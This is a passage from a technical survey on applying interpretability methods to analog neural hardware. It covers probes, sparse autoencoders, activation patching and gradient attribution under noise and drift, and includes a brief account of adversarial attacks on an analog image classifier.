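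Measuring an analog chip more precisely can't solve this problem, because the problem remains even when the weights are known exactly. Imprecise measurements make it worse, but probably not by much. Suppose an analyst reads weights to 4 bits and the largest weight is about four times the typical one. The rounding error is then roughly 15% of a typical weight. In the model above, a virtual weight is the sum of 256 products of two measured weights, one product for each shared dimension. If the errors are independent and the features overlap at random, the resulting uncertainty is about 0.15 × √2, or a fifth, of the size of a typical interference weight.

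This estimate supports reading a crossbar to 4 or 5 bits and spending any further effort elsewhere, with two reservations. Errors that neighboring cells share, such as those from uncorrected drift or a temperature change, don't cancel in the sum as independent errors do. Also, the measure that worked for Turner and colleagues requires running the network on hundreds of millions of pieces of text and following the effect of each weight, so the analyst would have to load the readings into a digital copy accurate enough to substitute for the chip.

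## Reading internal activity with probes and sparse features

An analyst who can't recover or interpret an analog network's weights can still record its activations on known inputs, which is all that probes and sparse autoencoders need. Many chips already produce these recordings in digital form, while others need extra circuitry.

### Where activations can be measured

Some crossbar chips, such as BrainScaleS-2, digitize every column's output. On these chips, the analyst copies the same number that the next layer receives, so reading it adds no error. Any noise in the number also affects the rest of the computation.

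In an all-analog design, the signal remains a voltage or a beam of light, so the analyst needs a tap, a connection that carries a copy of the signal to a converter. A tap can change the signal it measures. If a voltage is stored as charge on an isolated capacitor, attaching a wire with 5% of that capacitor's capacitance draws off some of the charge and lowers the voltage by nearly 5%. A small amplifier next to the capacitor mostly prevents this, but it uses area and power. In an optical network, a tap diverts some of the light that the next layer would have received.

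Designers therefore tend to give the chip few outputs for reading voltages. *A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores* (2018) describes a prototype with an amplifier in each of its 32 neurons but only two outputs, so an experimenter could watch two voltages at a time. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that BrainScaleS-1, which occupies a whole silicon wafer, could sample 12 voltages at once. Wafer-scale networks on that system had up to 200,000 neurons.

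BrainScaleS-2 has its converters on the chip, with 1,024 parallel channels, according to *Demonstrating Analog Inference on the BrainScaleS-2 Mobile System* (2021). Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, used them to record a network of spiking neurons. Each neuron has a membrane voltage, which rises as input arrives and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. The chip sampled the voltages of 256 neurons every 1.7 microseconds and recorded the time of every spike. Spikes are the only signals these neurons send each other, so the recording includes everything that passed between them, but not the currents flowing into each neuron, which the team estimated with a software model.

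The team needed these recordings for training, but a probe could use them equally well. Their main limitation is sampling speed, because the network's classifications of handwritten digits reached full accuracy within 8 microseconds of the first input spike, which leaves time for about five voltage samples per neuron. *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate converter that samples faster and more finely but records only single neurons. Recording 256 neurons produces 1.2 gigabits of data per second, and recording a million at the same rate would produce almost 5 terabits per second.

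Recording all the neurons in the same run matters because no later run will be identical. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) repeatedly applied the same one-millisecond current to one BrainScaleS-2 neuron. The voltage followed a similar course each time, and the spikes lined up well at the start, but their timing diverged as the run went on. An analyst limited to 12 neurons per run would need about 17,000 runs to cover a network of 200,000, and could not combine those recordings to reconstruct the network's state during any single run.

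### How noise limits a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the probe has to distinguish two equally common classes of input, such as sentences in the past and present tense. Sentences also differ in other ways, so the totals vary within each class. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in both classes, and the two averages are Δ apart, the best threshold is halfway between the averages. The probe makes a mistake when a total is more than Δ/2 from its class average in the direction of the other class. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(Δ/(2s)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

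Hardware noise with spread σ widens both curves. If it is independent of the input, the variances add and the spread becomes √(s² + σ²). Averaging n independent reads of the same input divides the noise variance by n but doesn't affect s. The accuracy is then

Φ(Δ / 2√(s² + σ²/n))

With Δ = 4 and s = 1, a probe on noiseless hardware is right 97.7% of the time. Hardware noise with σ = 1 reduces this to 92.1%, which more than triples the errors. Averaging four reads raises accuracy to 96.3%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 97.4%. Further reads barely help, because the remaining errors come from differences between the sentences.

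Fixed mismatch, such as a column that always reads 10% high, doesn't appear in the formula because a probe fitted on the same chip learns weights and a threshold that allow for it.

If the noise comes from the measuring circuit, the analyst can read the same held voltage several times and average the results. If it arises in the computation, each read requires a new run of the network, and the average describes a typical run rather than any particular one. Someone monitoring a deployed network for signs of trouble has only one run, so they can't average out noise in the computation. Averaging also works badly for spikes whose timing varies, because misaligned spikes average to a low, broad bump that no single run contained.

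Averaging can also reveal information that the network cannot use. When a distinction is faint (Δ = 0.5, s = 0.1, σ = 1), an analyst who averages 100 runs can classify inputs with 96% accuracy, but the next layer receives only one noisy version, from which even the best threshold would be right just 60% of the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites a similar gap in human vision, where researchers could decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorized it. On analog hardware, single-run accuracy is the relevant measure of what later layers could use.

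### Noise that many channels share

A probe usually combines many channels, which makes it much more accurate when the noise in each channel is independent. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 1 in each of 100 channels, the hardware noise in each channel has a standard deviation of 1, and other variation within each class is negligible. A probe that uses one channel is right 69% of the time, while one that averages all 100 is almost never wrong, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1.

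If 10% of each channel's noise variance comes from a shared source, such as the supply voltage, the variance of the average is 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109, which gives a spread of 0.33 and an accuracy of 93.5%. Using a million channels would raise the accuracy only to 94.3%, because averaging cannot remove the error they share.

Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, found a similar pattern in the networks themselves. They measured noise in an optical network and used the results in a mathematical model. Fluctuations in the optical network's laser and in the device that shapes the light affected all neurons together. In a simulated network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, independent noise mostly averaged out between layers, while shared noise carried through. Noise in the single input neuron also became shared, since every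 later neuron received it.

Those simulations show shared noise near its worst, because all their connections are positive. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022) gives a more general rule for noise that adds to each signal. When shared and independent noise are equally strong, shared noise does more harm if the number of inputs times the square of the average weight exceeds the average squared weight. With 200 equal positive weights, the first quantity is 200 times the second. If positive and negative weights cancel, the first quantity is zero and the shared noise disappears from the sum.

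A probe is a weighted sum of channels, so the right weights can cancel noise the channels share. If one channel rises for past-tense sentences while another falls, subtracting the two preserves the distinction and removes any disturbance that moves both equally. Even a channel with no information about tense can help, since subtracting it removes noise it shares with the others. On a crossbar, a spare column could provide such a channel.

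Subtraction can't help when the noise changes the activations exactly as a change of class would. Neuroscientists call this information-limiting noise. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that it arises when a large group of neurons receives its input from a smaller group and inherits that group's noise. A wide layer fed by a narrow, noisy one inherits noise in the same way.

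Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for this effect in mice. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in the visual cortex while the animals watched moving stripes, and measured how much information a linear decoder could extract about the direction of movement. The information available from N neurons followed the formula

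I_N = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I_∞)

where c is the information each neuron adds at first and I_∞ is a ceiling. For small N, the information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and then it levels off. The team estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would supply 95% of the total.

They also shuffled the recordings so that each neuron's response came from a different viewing of the same stripes. This removed the shared noise, and the estimated information rose in every dataset. An analyst who records an analog chip a few channels at a time unintentionally does the same thing. A probe tested on these combined recordings could appear more accurate than it would be on any real run.

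### What analog noise does to a transformer's attention

*Attention Under Attack* (Rahman and Qian, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how analog noise changes a language model's internal activity. Rahman and Qian simulated analog versions of existing transformers using IBM's software and did not run any on a chip.

In a transformer, attention heads control how much each token, or piece of text, draws on the others. A head computes a query vector for each token and compares it with key vectors for all the tokens. The comparisons produce weights that sum to 1, which the head uses to mix a third set of vectors, the values. The simulation placed all the weight matrices in each transformer block, including those that produce the queries, keys and values, on crossbars of up to 256 by 256 cells.

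Their standard noise setting used a spread of 0.05 for weight errors (relative to the maximum conductance), 0.0175 for read noise and 0.04 for output noise. It also modeled phase-change memory with programming errors and drift, and corrected for overall drift by rescaling. They did not retrain the models to tolerate noise, and they averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Model | Sentiment (SST-2), accuracy | Logical inference (MNLI), accuracy | Question answering (SQuAD), F1 score |
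|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | not tested | 80 → 79 | not tested |
| BERT-base | 93 → 92 | 84 → 83 | 89 → 88 |
| ALBERT | 93 → 90 | not tested | not tested |
| RoBERTa-base | 94 → 92 | 87 → 85 | 95 → 89 |
| DeBERTa-large | not tested | 91 → 89 | 95 → 92 |

Accuracy on the two classification tasks fell by one to three points. Question answering scores fell more in two of the three models tested, and the loss grew with the length of the text, exceeding five points for both BERT and RoBERTa on the longest passages. Two newer language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, both lost 2.6 points on school science questions under standard noise. With half the noise they lost about 1.3 points, and with double the noise they lost 7.1 and 6.4 points respectively.

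Accuracy alone understates how much the simulated analog model differs from the original. On the inference task, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only two points, but its cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, rose from 0.48 to 1.40. The analog model gave mostly the same answers but assigned quite different probabilities to them.

Rahman and Qian applied noise to one kind of component at a time to find which were most sensitive. Noise in the query, key and value projections caused the largest losses, followed by noise in the projection that combines the heads' outputs. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has mixed in information from others, were the most robust. Rahman and Qian conclude that noise mainly disrupts where the model attends, rather than how it processes what it attends to.

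They then compared each head's attention weights in the digital and analog versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

KL = Σ A_digital · log(A_digital / A_analog)

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the digital model but 0.7 and 0.3 in the analog one, the divergence is 0.12. When RoBERTa answered questions, the divergence grew with depth and peaked in the final layers. A small group of heads accounted for much of it. In most heads, noise spread attention over more tokens.

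Rahman and Qian interpret the growth with depth as a sign that higher-level reasoning is more sensitive to noise. A simpler explanation is that later layers receive inputs already disturbed by every earlier layer, so they would diverge more even if all layers were equally sensitive. Applying noise to one layer at a time would distinguish these explanations. The growth may also level off in deeper models. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (2021) found that accumulated noise generally stays within a limit however many layers a network has, although its analysis covers fully connected layers rather than attention.

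The study compares analog internals with digital ones but does not test whether the analog internals can be interpreted. If noise shifted every activation by the same fixed amount, the divergence could be large, yet a probe fitted to the analog activations would lose no accuracy. The results suggest caution in reusing explanations of the digital model on the analog version, especially for the last layers. Measuring how well probes work on the analog version would require fitting them to its activations and comparing repeated runs of the same input.

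### Sparse autoencoders on noisy activations

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly even on digital models, so hardware noise adds to an existing error. In the simulations by Rasch and colleagues, an analog multiplication was typically off by about 15% of the size of the correct answer, or roughly 2% of its variance. An autoencoder that reproduces 90% of its input's variance misses 10%, several times the hardware error. Hardware errors build up over successive layers, though, so the gap would be smaller deep in a network.

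The size of a reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict how much it will harm a model's performance. He, Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on three kinds of activation in Qwen3 language models (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The autoencoders generally reproduced a substantial share of the variance in all three, but replacing the original activations with the reconstructions hurt performance most for attention outputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an earlier test of this kind, in which researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The one-to-three-point losses that Rahman and Qian found on classification tasks look mild beside this, although the two measures aren't directly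 comparable.

Autoencoder error is also partly predictable, unlike run-to-run noise, which cannot be predicted from the input. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a simple linear formula can predict about half of an autoencoder's error vector from the activation itself. An analyst can therefore separate the error from the noise by processing the same input many times and averaging the activations. Whatever the autoencoder still fails to reconstruct in the average is mostly its own error.

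An autoencoder might remove some noise, because noise usually spreads over all the directions in activation space, while the reconstruction uses only a few. If 64 features are active in a space of 768 dimensions, and the noise doesn't change which features are active, the reconstruction keeps about a twelfth of the noise variance.

The choice of features is more fragile. Many autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a tiny change in score can remove a feature just above the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 by rewording sentences without changing their meaning. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Rare features were affected most, surviving rewording on average 65% of the time when k was 32 but only 50% when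 k was 128.

Hardware noise could also move scores across the cutoff, although rewording a sentence changes activations more systematically than random noise does. A direct test would run one input a hundred times on a chip and count how often each feature appears. If rare features appear in only some runs, a method from Huang and colleagues might help. They trained the autoencoder to keep a sentence's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changed. This raised the survival of rare features on new sentences from 47% to 56% in GPT-2 but did not help in Gemma-2-9B. To adapt the method to hardware noise, repeated runs of the same input could replace the reworded sentences.

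Autoencoders also vary with their random initialization, even when the model and data stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize them. They counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, the two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features still had clear, testable meanings, so each autoencoder had missed interpretable features that the other found.

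The share of features that recur across training runs depends heavily on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders at each of three values of k on a small language model. About 64% of features recurred in all three autoencoders when k was 64, 56% when it was 128, and 3% when it was 256. Much of the drop at 256 came from features that had almost stopped activating, but even among the active features only 16% recurred. Together with the rewording results, this favors a small k on analog hardware, although a small k makes reconstructions less accurate.

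Features that fail to recur from one autoencoder to the next can still reflect structure in the model's activations. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features appeared either in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation, and each had little effect. Yet as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder. Each autoencoder seems to describe this region with a different set of directions.

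### When a probe goes stale

Drift can make a probe inaccurate without removing any of the information it was built to detect. Suppose the probe's total averages 8 for one class and 12 for the other, with a spread of 1 and a threshold of 10, which gives an accuracy of 97.7%. If every cell has a drift coefficient of 0.05, the activations shrink by about 10% between the first day after programming and the eighth. The averages become 7.2 and 10.8, and the spread becomes 0.9. With the threshold still at 10, the probe misclassifies 19% of the higher class, and its overall accuracy falls to 90.6%. After three months, the activations are 20% below their first-day values, both averages are under the threshold, and accuracy is 65%.

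Lowering the threshold to 8 restores the original 97.7%, because the averages and the spread have shrunk together. (In practice, any readout noise that doesn't shrink would matter slightly more.)

Real cells drift at different rates, so the activations also change direction. If the difference between the classes turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the separation along that direction falls from Δ to Δ·cos θ. With equal variation in all directions, a turn of 30 degrees would reduce accuracy from 97.7% to 95.8%. Correcting the threshold and scale is therefore the first priority. Summ and colleagues found that heating a chip shifted its columns by different amounts, so temperature changes require a separate correction for each column.

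Researchers who decode movements from brain recordings have a harder version of this problem. Their electrodes move slightly and, over several weeks, end up recording different neurons. Refitting the decoder each day works, but it requires the person or animal to repeat known movements. Researchers can instead keep the old decoder and transform the new recordings to match the old ones. This relies on the observation that the main patterns of activity across many neurons change more slowly than the set of neurons being recorded.

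One method rotates today's activations to align them with reference activations. Let A be a table of reference activations with one row per input, and B the corresponding table from today. After subtracting each column's average, the analyst finds the rotation R that brings BR as close as possible to A. The singular value decomposition BᵀA = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, R = UVᵀ. Canonical correlation analysis is more flexible and finds the directions in each table that correlate most strongly with each other. When the two days have no matching inputs, other methods align only the overall shapes of the two sets of data points, which risks matching the wrong patterns if those shapes are symmetrical.

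Recordings from a chip are easier to realign than recordings from a brain, because each channel remains the same physical column and the analyst can replay exactly the same inputs, so the rows of A and B always correspond. Aligning 512 channels takes at least 512 varied inputs, and more if the recordings are noisy. In its fastest mode, BrainScaleS-2 classified over 85,000 small images a second, so ten thousand inputs would take a fraction of a second, plus the time to transfer the recordings. The same transformation updates every probe and sparse autoencoder fitted to that layer, without new labels.

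The analyst should check the alignment on inputs that weren't used to fit it, because a transformation with enough parameters can match the calibration inputs perfectly and still fail on new ones. If the mismatch on new inputs is much larger than the difference between two runs on the same day, drift has probably changed what the layer computes, and the old probes need refitting.

### Matching features between devices

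BrainScaleS-2 chips differ in their components and behavior even after calibration (*On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations*, 2023). How hard it is to match features between two chips depends on how each chip got its weights. If an engineer programs the same digital weights into both, channel 40 on one corresponds to channel 40 on the other. The chips then differ mainly by errors like those from drift, so the realignment used for drift should work here too.

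Networks trained separately on each chip are harder to compare. Cramer and colleagues deliberately varied the thresholds and time constants of the neurons on their chip by up to 30%, and training compensated with hardly any loss of accuracy. Two chips could therefore perform equally well while using their channels in unrelated ways.

The usual test for matching features, the cosine similarity between their directions, would then be misleading. It works in the studies of random seeds because both autoencoders describe the same model's activations, so their directions share one set of axes. As a control, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries. No pair of features passed the 0.7 threshold, although the rotation preserved the dictionary's structure. Two devices with different internal axes could produce the same result even if all their features had identical meanings.

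Comparing when features activate avoids this problem. The analyst gives both devices the same inputs and correlates each feature's strength on one device with every feature's strength on the other. Lim and colleagues used this check within a single model. Features that matched by direction had a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had 0.03 or less, so true matches should be easy to recognize.

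Hardware noise limits how strongly a feature's values on two devices can correlate. If noise makes up 20% of the feature's variance on each device, identical features will correlate at only 0.8. Averaging four runs per input raises the limit to 0.94. The analyst can find the limit by correlating a feature with itself across two sets of runs on the same device.

The comparison also has to account for variation between autoencoder training runs. If two chips share only 30% of their features, hardware may not be the cause, since Paulo and Belrose found the same overlap with no hardware differences. A fair baseline is the overlap between two autoencoders trained with different seeds on activations from the same chip. Aligning the activations of both chips and training one autoencoder on the combined data may work better, because it removes differences caused by the seed. The analyst could also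 compare whole regions of activation space, which Gerasimov and colleagues found more reproducible than individual features.

This has a reasonable chance of working, at least for digital originals. Lim and colleagues cite work by Lan and co-authors, who found similar sets of features in different language models, especially in the middle layers. The differences between those models went far beyond manufacturing variations in hardware, but the models also had much more capacity and training data than any network now trained directly on an analog chip. A small network that relies on the quirks of its device may have features with no counterpart elsewhere, and these would remain unmatched in the correlation test no matter how many runs the analyst averaged.

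## Intervening and tracing causes when no run repeats exactly

Probes and sparse autoencoders can show that an analog network's activity contains certain information. To learn whether the network uses it, an analyst has to change an internal signal and measure the effect on the output. Activation patching does this directly, while attribution estimates the effect from gradients. Patching compares runs, but on analog hardware two runs differ even when the analyst changes nothing.

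### What a patch measures on a digital model

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses a grammar task in which a language model has to match a verb to its subject. The model should continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. A common measure of the model's behavior is its total score for singular verbs minus its total score for plural ones.

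Suppose this measure is 3.0 for the singular sentence. The researcher runs the plural sentence, records one attention head's output, and then reruns the singular sentence with the recorded output in place of the head's own. The measure falls to 2.9. Nothing else changed between the two runs of the singular sentence, so the head's effect for this pair of sentences is exactly −0.1, and repeating the experiment would give −0.1 again.

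Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect as a difference of two expected values:

S = E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]

Here x is the singular sentence, x′ is the plural one, M(x) is the component's value when the network processes x, and Y(x, m) is the output measure when the network processes x with the component set to m. Each expected value is the result of one run on a deterministic digital model, but on an analog device it is an average that the analyst can only estimate.

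### The same patch on a noisy device

Suppose the output measure fluctuates from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between one patched and one unpatched run then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. If the true effect is −0.1, a single comparison will have the wrong sign 44% of the time, so the analyst has to average many runs of each kind.

Averaging doesn't determine which value to write into a component. A fixed value sets the component's average but also removes its noise, which can affect the output by itself. For example, if a unit passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, and its input fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its output averages 0.40. Holding the input at 0 reduces the output to 0, although the average input hasn't changed.

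A better procedure is to record the component over many runs of the plural sentence and write in a different recorded value each time. This preserves the size of the noise but not its relation to the noise in other channels. If the next layer subtracts two channels to cancel a disturbance they share, patching one of them spoils the cancellation. The analyst can measure both side effects with a control experiment that patches in values recorded from other runs of the *same* sentence. This should have no effect if the patch changes only what it is meant to change.

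### Writing a value into a circuit

Patching is easiest on crossbar chips that digitize the output of every layer. IBM's software for the HERMES chip can store each layer's inputs and outputs, so a patch just changes a number in memory before the next converter turns it into a voltage. No other signal in the same layer changes. A patch can't change a value by less than one converter level, and BrainScaleS-2 has only 32 levels.

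To intervene in an all-analog circuit, the analyst has to attach a voltage or current source. *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (Lin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes resistor networks in which any connection can have a source. The currents settle throughout the network at once, so a source in one place generally changes the voltages everywhere.

Three equal resistors connect a 1-volt input to ground in series. The junction nearer the input, A, settles at 0.67 volts and the other junction, B, at 0.33 volts. If the analyst patches B by forcing it to 0.5 volts, A rises to 0.75 volts and the input supplies less current. In a digital network, by contrast, patching a later layer never changes an earlier one during the same pass.

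A voltage source holds B at a fixed level and suppresses its noise, while a current source raises B's average voltage but leaves it free to fluctuate. If each resistor is 1 kilohm, injecting 0.25 milliamperes at B raises that average from 0.33 to 0.5 volts. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) proposes using this technique for training, by injecting currents at the output nodes of a memristor network, which then settles into a new equilibrium.

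Designers can confine a patch's effects to later stages by placing one-way amplifiers between stages, though these take up area and use power. The switch that connects the source can still leave a little charge behind when it opens. A control patch that writes in the signal's existing value would reveal this disturbance.

Even a perfectly clean patch may mislead, because the rest of the network reacts to it. Hu and colleagues note that briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. This suggests that sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream. They also cite evidence that later parts of a language model partly compensate when researchers disable attention heads. A patch therefore measures how the whole network responds to a change, on both analog and digital hardware.

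### How many runs a patch needs

Suppose the analyst makes n patched and n unpatched runs. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the run-to-run noise. A conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate counts an effect as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass this test 80% of the time, the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

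n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

For σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, n is 392 runs per condition, or 784 in total. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

The formula assumes that noise is independent between runs. Slow drift violates this assumption, and if all the patched runs come after all the unpatched ones, drift can look like an effect of the patch. Alternating patched and unpatched runs largely solves the problem, because neighboring runs have nearly the same drift, which cancels when they are compared.

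Screening a whole network takes many more measurements. If an analyst tests 10,000 components separately and none has any effect, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500 false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm near 5% requires raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.56 standard errors, which increases n to about 1,460.

| Experiment | Total runs | Time at 85,000 runs per second |
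|---|---|---|
| One component | 784 | 0.009 seconds |
| 10,000 components, 5% false-alarm rate for each | 7.8 million | 1.5 minutes |
| 10,000 components, 5% chance of any false alarm | 29 million | 6 minutes |
| The same, with 100 components patched in each run | About 85,000 | 1 second |

The last column uses the speed of BrainScaleS-2 in its fastest mode. Analog hardware can thus make up for much of the time that noise adds, as long as the patches don't slow it down. At ten runs a second, the 29 million runs would take over a month.

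Better experimental design can save even more time than faster runs. All the tests can share one large set of unpatched runs, spread over the experiment to track drift, which cuts the 29 million runs to about a quarter of that number. The design in the last row of the table goes further by patching a random 100 components in each run and using regression to separate their effects. As with the Hadamard patterns for reading weights, each run then gives information about many components. But this design assumes that effects add up, which is false when components compensate for one another, so components that look important would need a separate test.

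### Gradients from a digital model

Attribution uses gradients to avoid patching components one at a time. Exact patching takes two runs per connection for every pair of inputs, according to Méloux and colleagues. Wu and colleagues note that a gradient method can score every connection in a digital model with only two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass is harder than the forward passes on analog hardware.

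In physics-aware training, the device processes the input and a computer records the output of each layer. A digital model of the device then computes the gradients, using the recorded outputs instead of simulated ones. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* first demonstrated the method on an optical network with five layers and about 250 physical parameters. The network learned to tell seven spoken vowels apart with 93% accuracy. Training entirely in simulation reached only about 40% on the real device, because small errors in an otherwise accurate simulation built up from layer to layer.

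Momeni and colleagues explain that the digital model can be imperfect as long as its gradient points in roughly the right direction. Each training step starts with a new run of the device, so the method always uses the true error and can correct for an imperfect step.

Attribution has no such correction. If the digital model underestimates one component's gradient by half, training may still succeed, but the component's estimated influence will be half its true value. Successful physics-aware training therefore doesn't show that the gradients are accurate enough for interpretability. An analyst would have to compare some of them with the effects of actual patches.

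### Gradients from the device itself

The simplest method without a digital model is to nudge one signal slightly and measure how much the output changes. It takes one experiment per signal, and noise makes small nudges unreliable. With output noise of 0.5 and a nudge of 0.1, a gradient estimated from one pair of runs has an error of about 7. Larger nudges reduce the error, but the result reflects the network's curvature as well as its gradient. A nudge as large as the full difference between two inputs is an activation patch. Momeni and colleagues also describe a variant that nudges all the parameters at once in random directions, which has the same advantages as patching 100 components together.

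In some circuits, an analyst can measure all the gradients in one experiment. In the chain of three resistors, injecting 0.25 milliamperes at B raises the voltage at A by 0.083 volts, and injecting the same current at A raises the voltage at B by the same amount. This symmetry, called reciprocity, holds in any network of ordinary resistors. If B is the output, the analyst can inject a current there and record the voltage change at every other junction. Each change shows how strongly a current injected at that junction would affect the output.

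Lin and colleagues use reciprocity to compute exact gradients for training. After a normal run, they apply the output error as a current and combine the response with the currents from the first run. In simulations, their network learned to classify breast tumors with 90% accuracy.

Equilibrium propagation extends the idea to nonlinear circuits that settle into a steady state. The device first settles freely, then settles again while a weak signal nudges its output toward the desired value. For a resistor, the gradient is

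∂J/∂r = lim (i_nudged² − i_free²) / 2β  as β → 0

where J is the output error, r the resistance, i the current through it and β the strength of the nudge. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) describes the estimate as unbiased and free of variance, in contrast to methods that inject noise. That is true of the mathematics, but on a noisy device the formula divides the difference between two similar measurements by a small number. If the current is 1 and each reading has an error of 0.001, a nudge of 0.01 gives the gradient an error of about 0.14. A nudge of 0.1 reduces this to 0.014 but introduces more bias.

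*Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (Bösch, Gediz and colleagues, 2026) works out when a device can compute its own gradients. For a linear system, reciprocity is enough, and the test signal can be as strong as the device's linear range allows, which makes noise much easier to overcome. A nonlinear system that settles into a stable state requires tiny nudges and must respond reciprocally to them. If a nonlinear system's output depends on how the system changes over time, the experimenter must also be able to make the system retrace its path in reverse, which ordinary energy loss prevents. The paper's list of representative experiments includes several linear systems but only two nonlinear ones, one of which had a single nonlinear element.

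These methods have an advantage over a digital model when each parameter enters the device's equations linearly, because the gradient formula then uses only measured signals, not the parameter's value. The result therefore applies to the device in its present condition, and slow drift or an unknown calibration error doesn't bias it. The analyst still has to know how the parts are connected and what kind of equation each part follows.

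The one-way amplifiers that make patches cleaner also destroy reciprocity between stages. An analyst can still send signals backward through each crossbar separately, because driving the columns and measuring the rows multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix. Momeni and colleagues report that digital circuits usually handle the nonlinear steps in between. According to *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation*, gradient errors from mismatch still accumulate from layer to layer.

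### An attacker's gradients on a real chip

Research on adversarial attacks tests in practice how well an outsider can estimate gradients. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a network misclassifies it, and the strongest attacks use gradients to choose the change. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which crossbar imperfections weakened gradient-based attacks, but attackers with a model of the hardware could get around this.

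*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* reports attacks on a real HERMES chip. The target, a ten-class image classifier, was 88.42% accurate in software and 84.31% accurate on the chip. The team first estimated the weights from 2,000 random multiplications on each crossbar. They then ran an image through the chip, recorded the inputs to every layer, and put the recordings and the estimated weights into a digital copy of the network. They used the copy's gradient to alter the image before running it through the chip again. Physics-aware training also uses the hardware for the forward pass and a digital model for the gradient.

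The attacks targeted 1,000 images, 100 from each category, and the evaluation was repeated ten times because of the noise. An attack counted as successful only if the network had classified the original image correctly. Altered images alternated with the originals to cancel drift. Each step of an attack depended on the result of the one before, so the chip couldn't process the steps in parallel. Drift during these slow attacks could require re-estimating the weights.

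Attacks with the chip in the loop succeeded more often than attacks designed on a general model of the chip, so measuring the individual device gave the attacker useful information that the general model lacked. The chip-in-the-loop attacks were still less effective than similar attacks on a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights. The paper plots success rates over a range of attack strengths and doesn't give a single figure for the gap.

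The gap doesn't directly measure the quality of the gradients. An attack that changes one pixel and uses only the network's output scores was also less effective on the chip. Noise can also make a well-designed attack fail when the altered image is run again. In separate simulations, fixed errors and run-to-run noise protected the network about equally when they reduced its accuracy by the same amount. If run-to-run noise were the main obstacle to estimating gradients, it should have protected the network better than fixed errors did.

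This is moderately encouraging for interpretability. An outsider with access to each layer's inputs can obtain gradients good enough to steer a real analog network toward mistakes. Attribution is harder because the relative sizes of many gradients must be right, and nobody measured that here.

### Digital models do not always repeat either

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of whether a digital language model gives the same answer every time. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to tell them about Richard Feynman, with the model set to always select the highest-scoring next token. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

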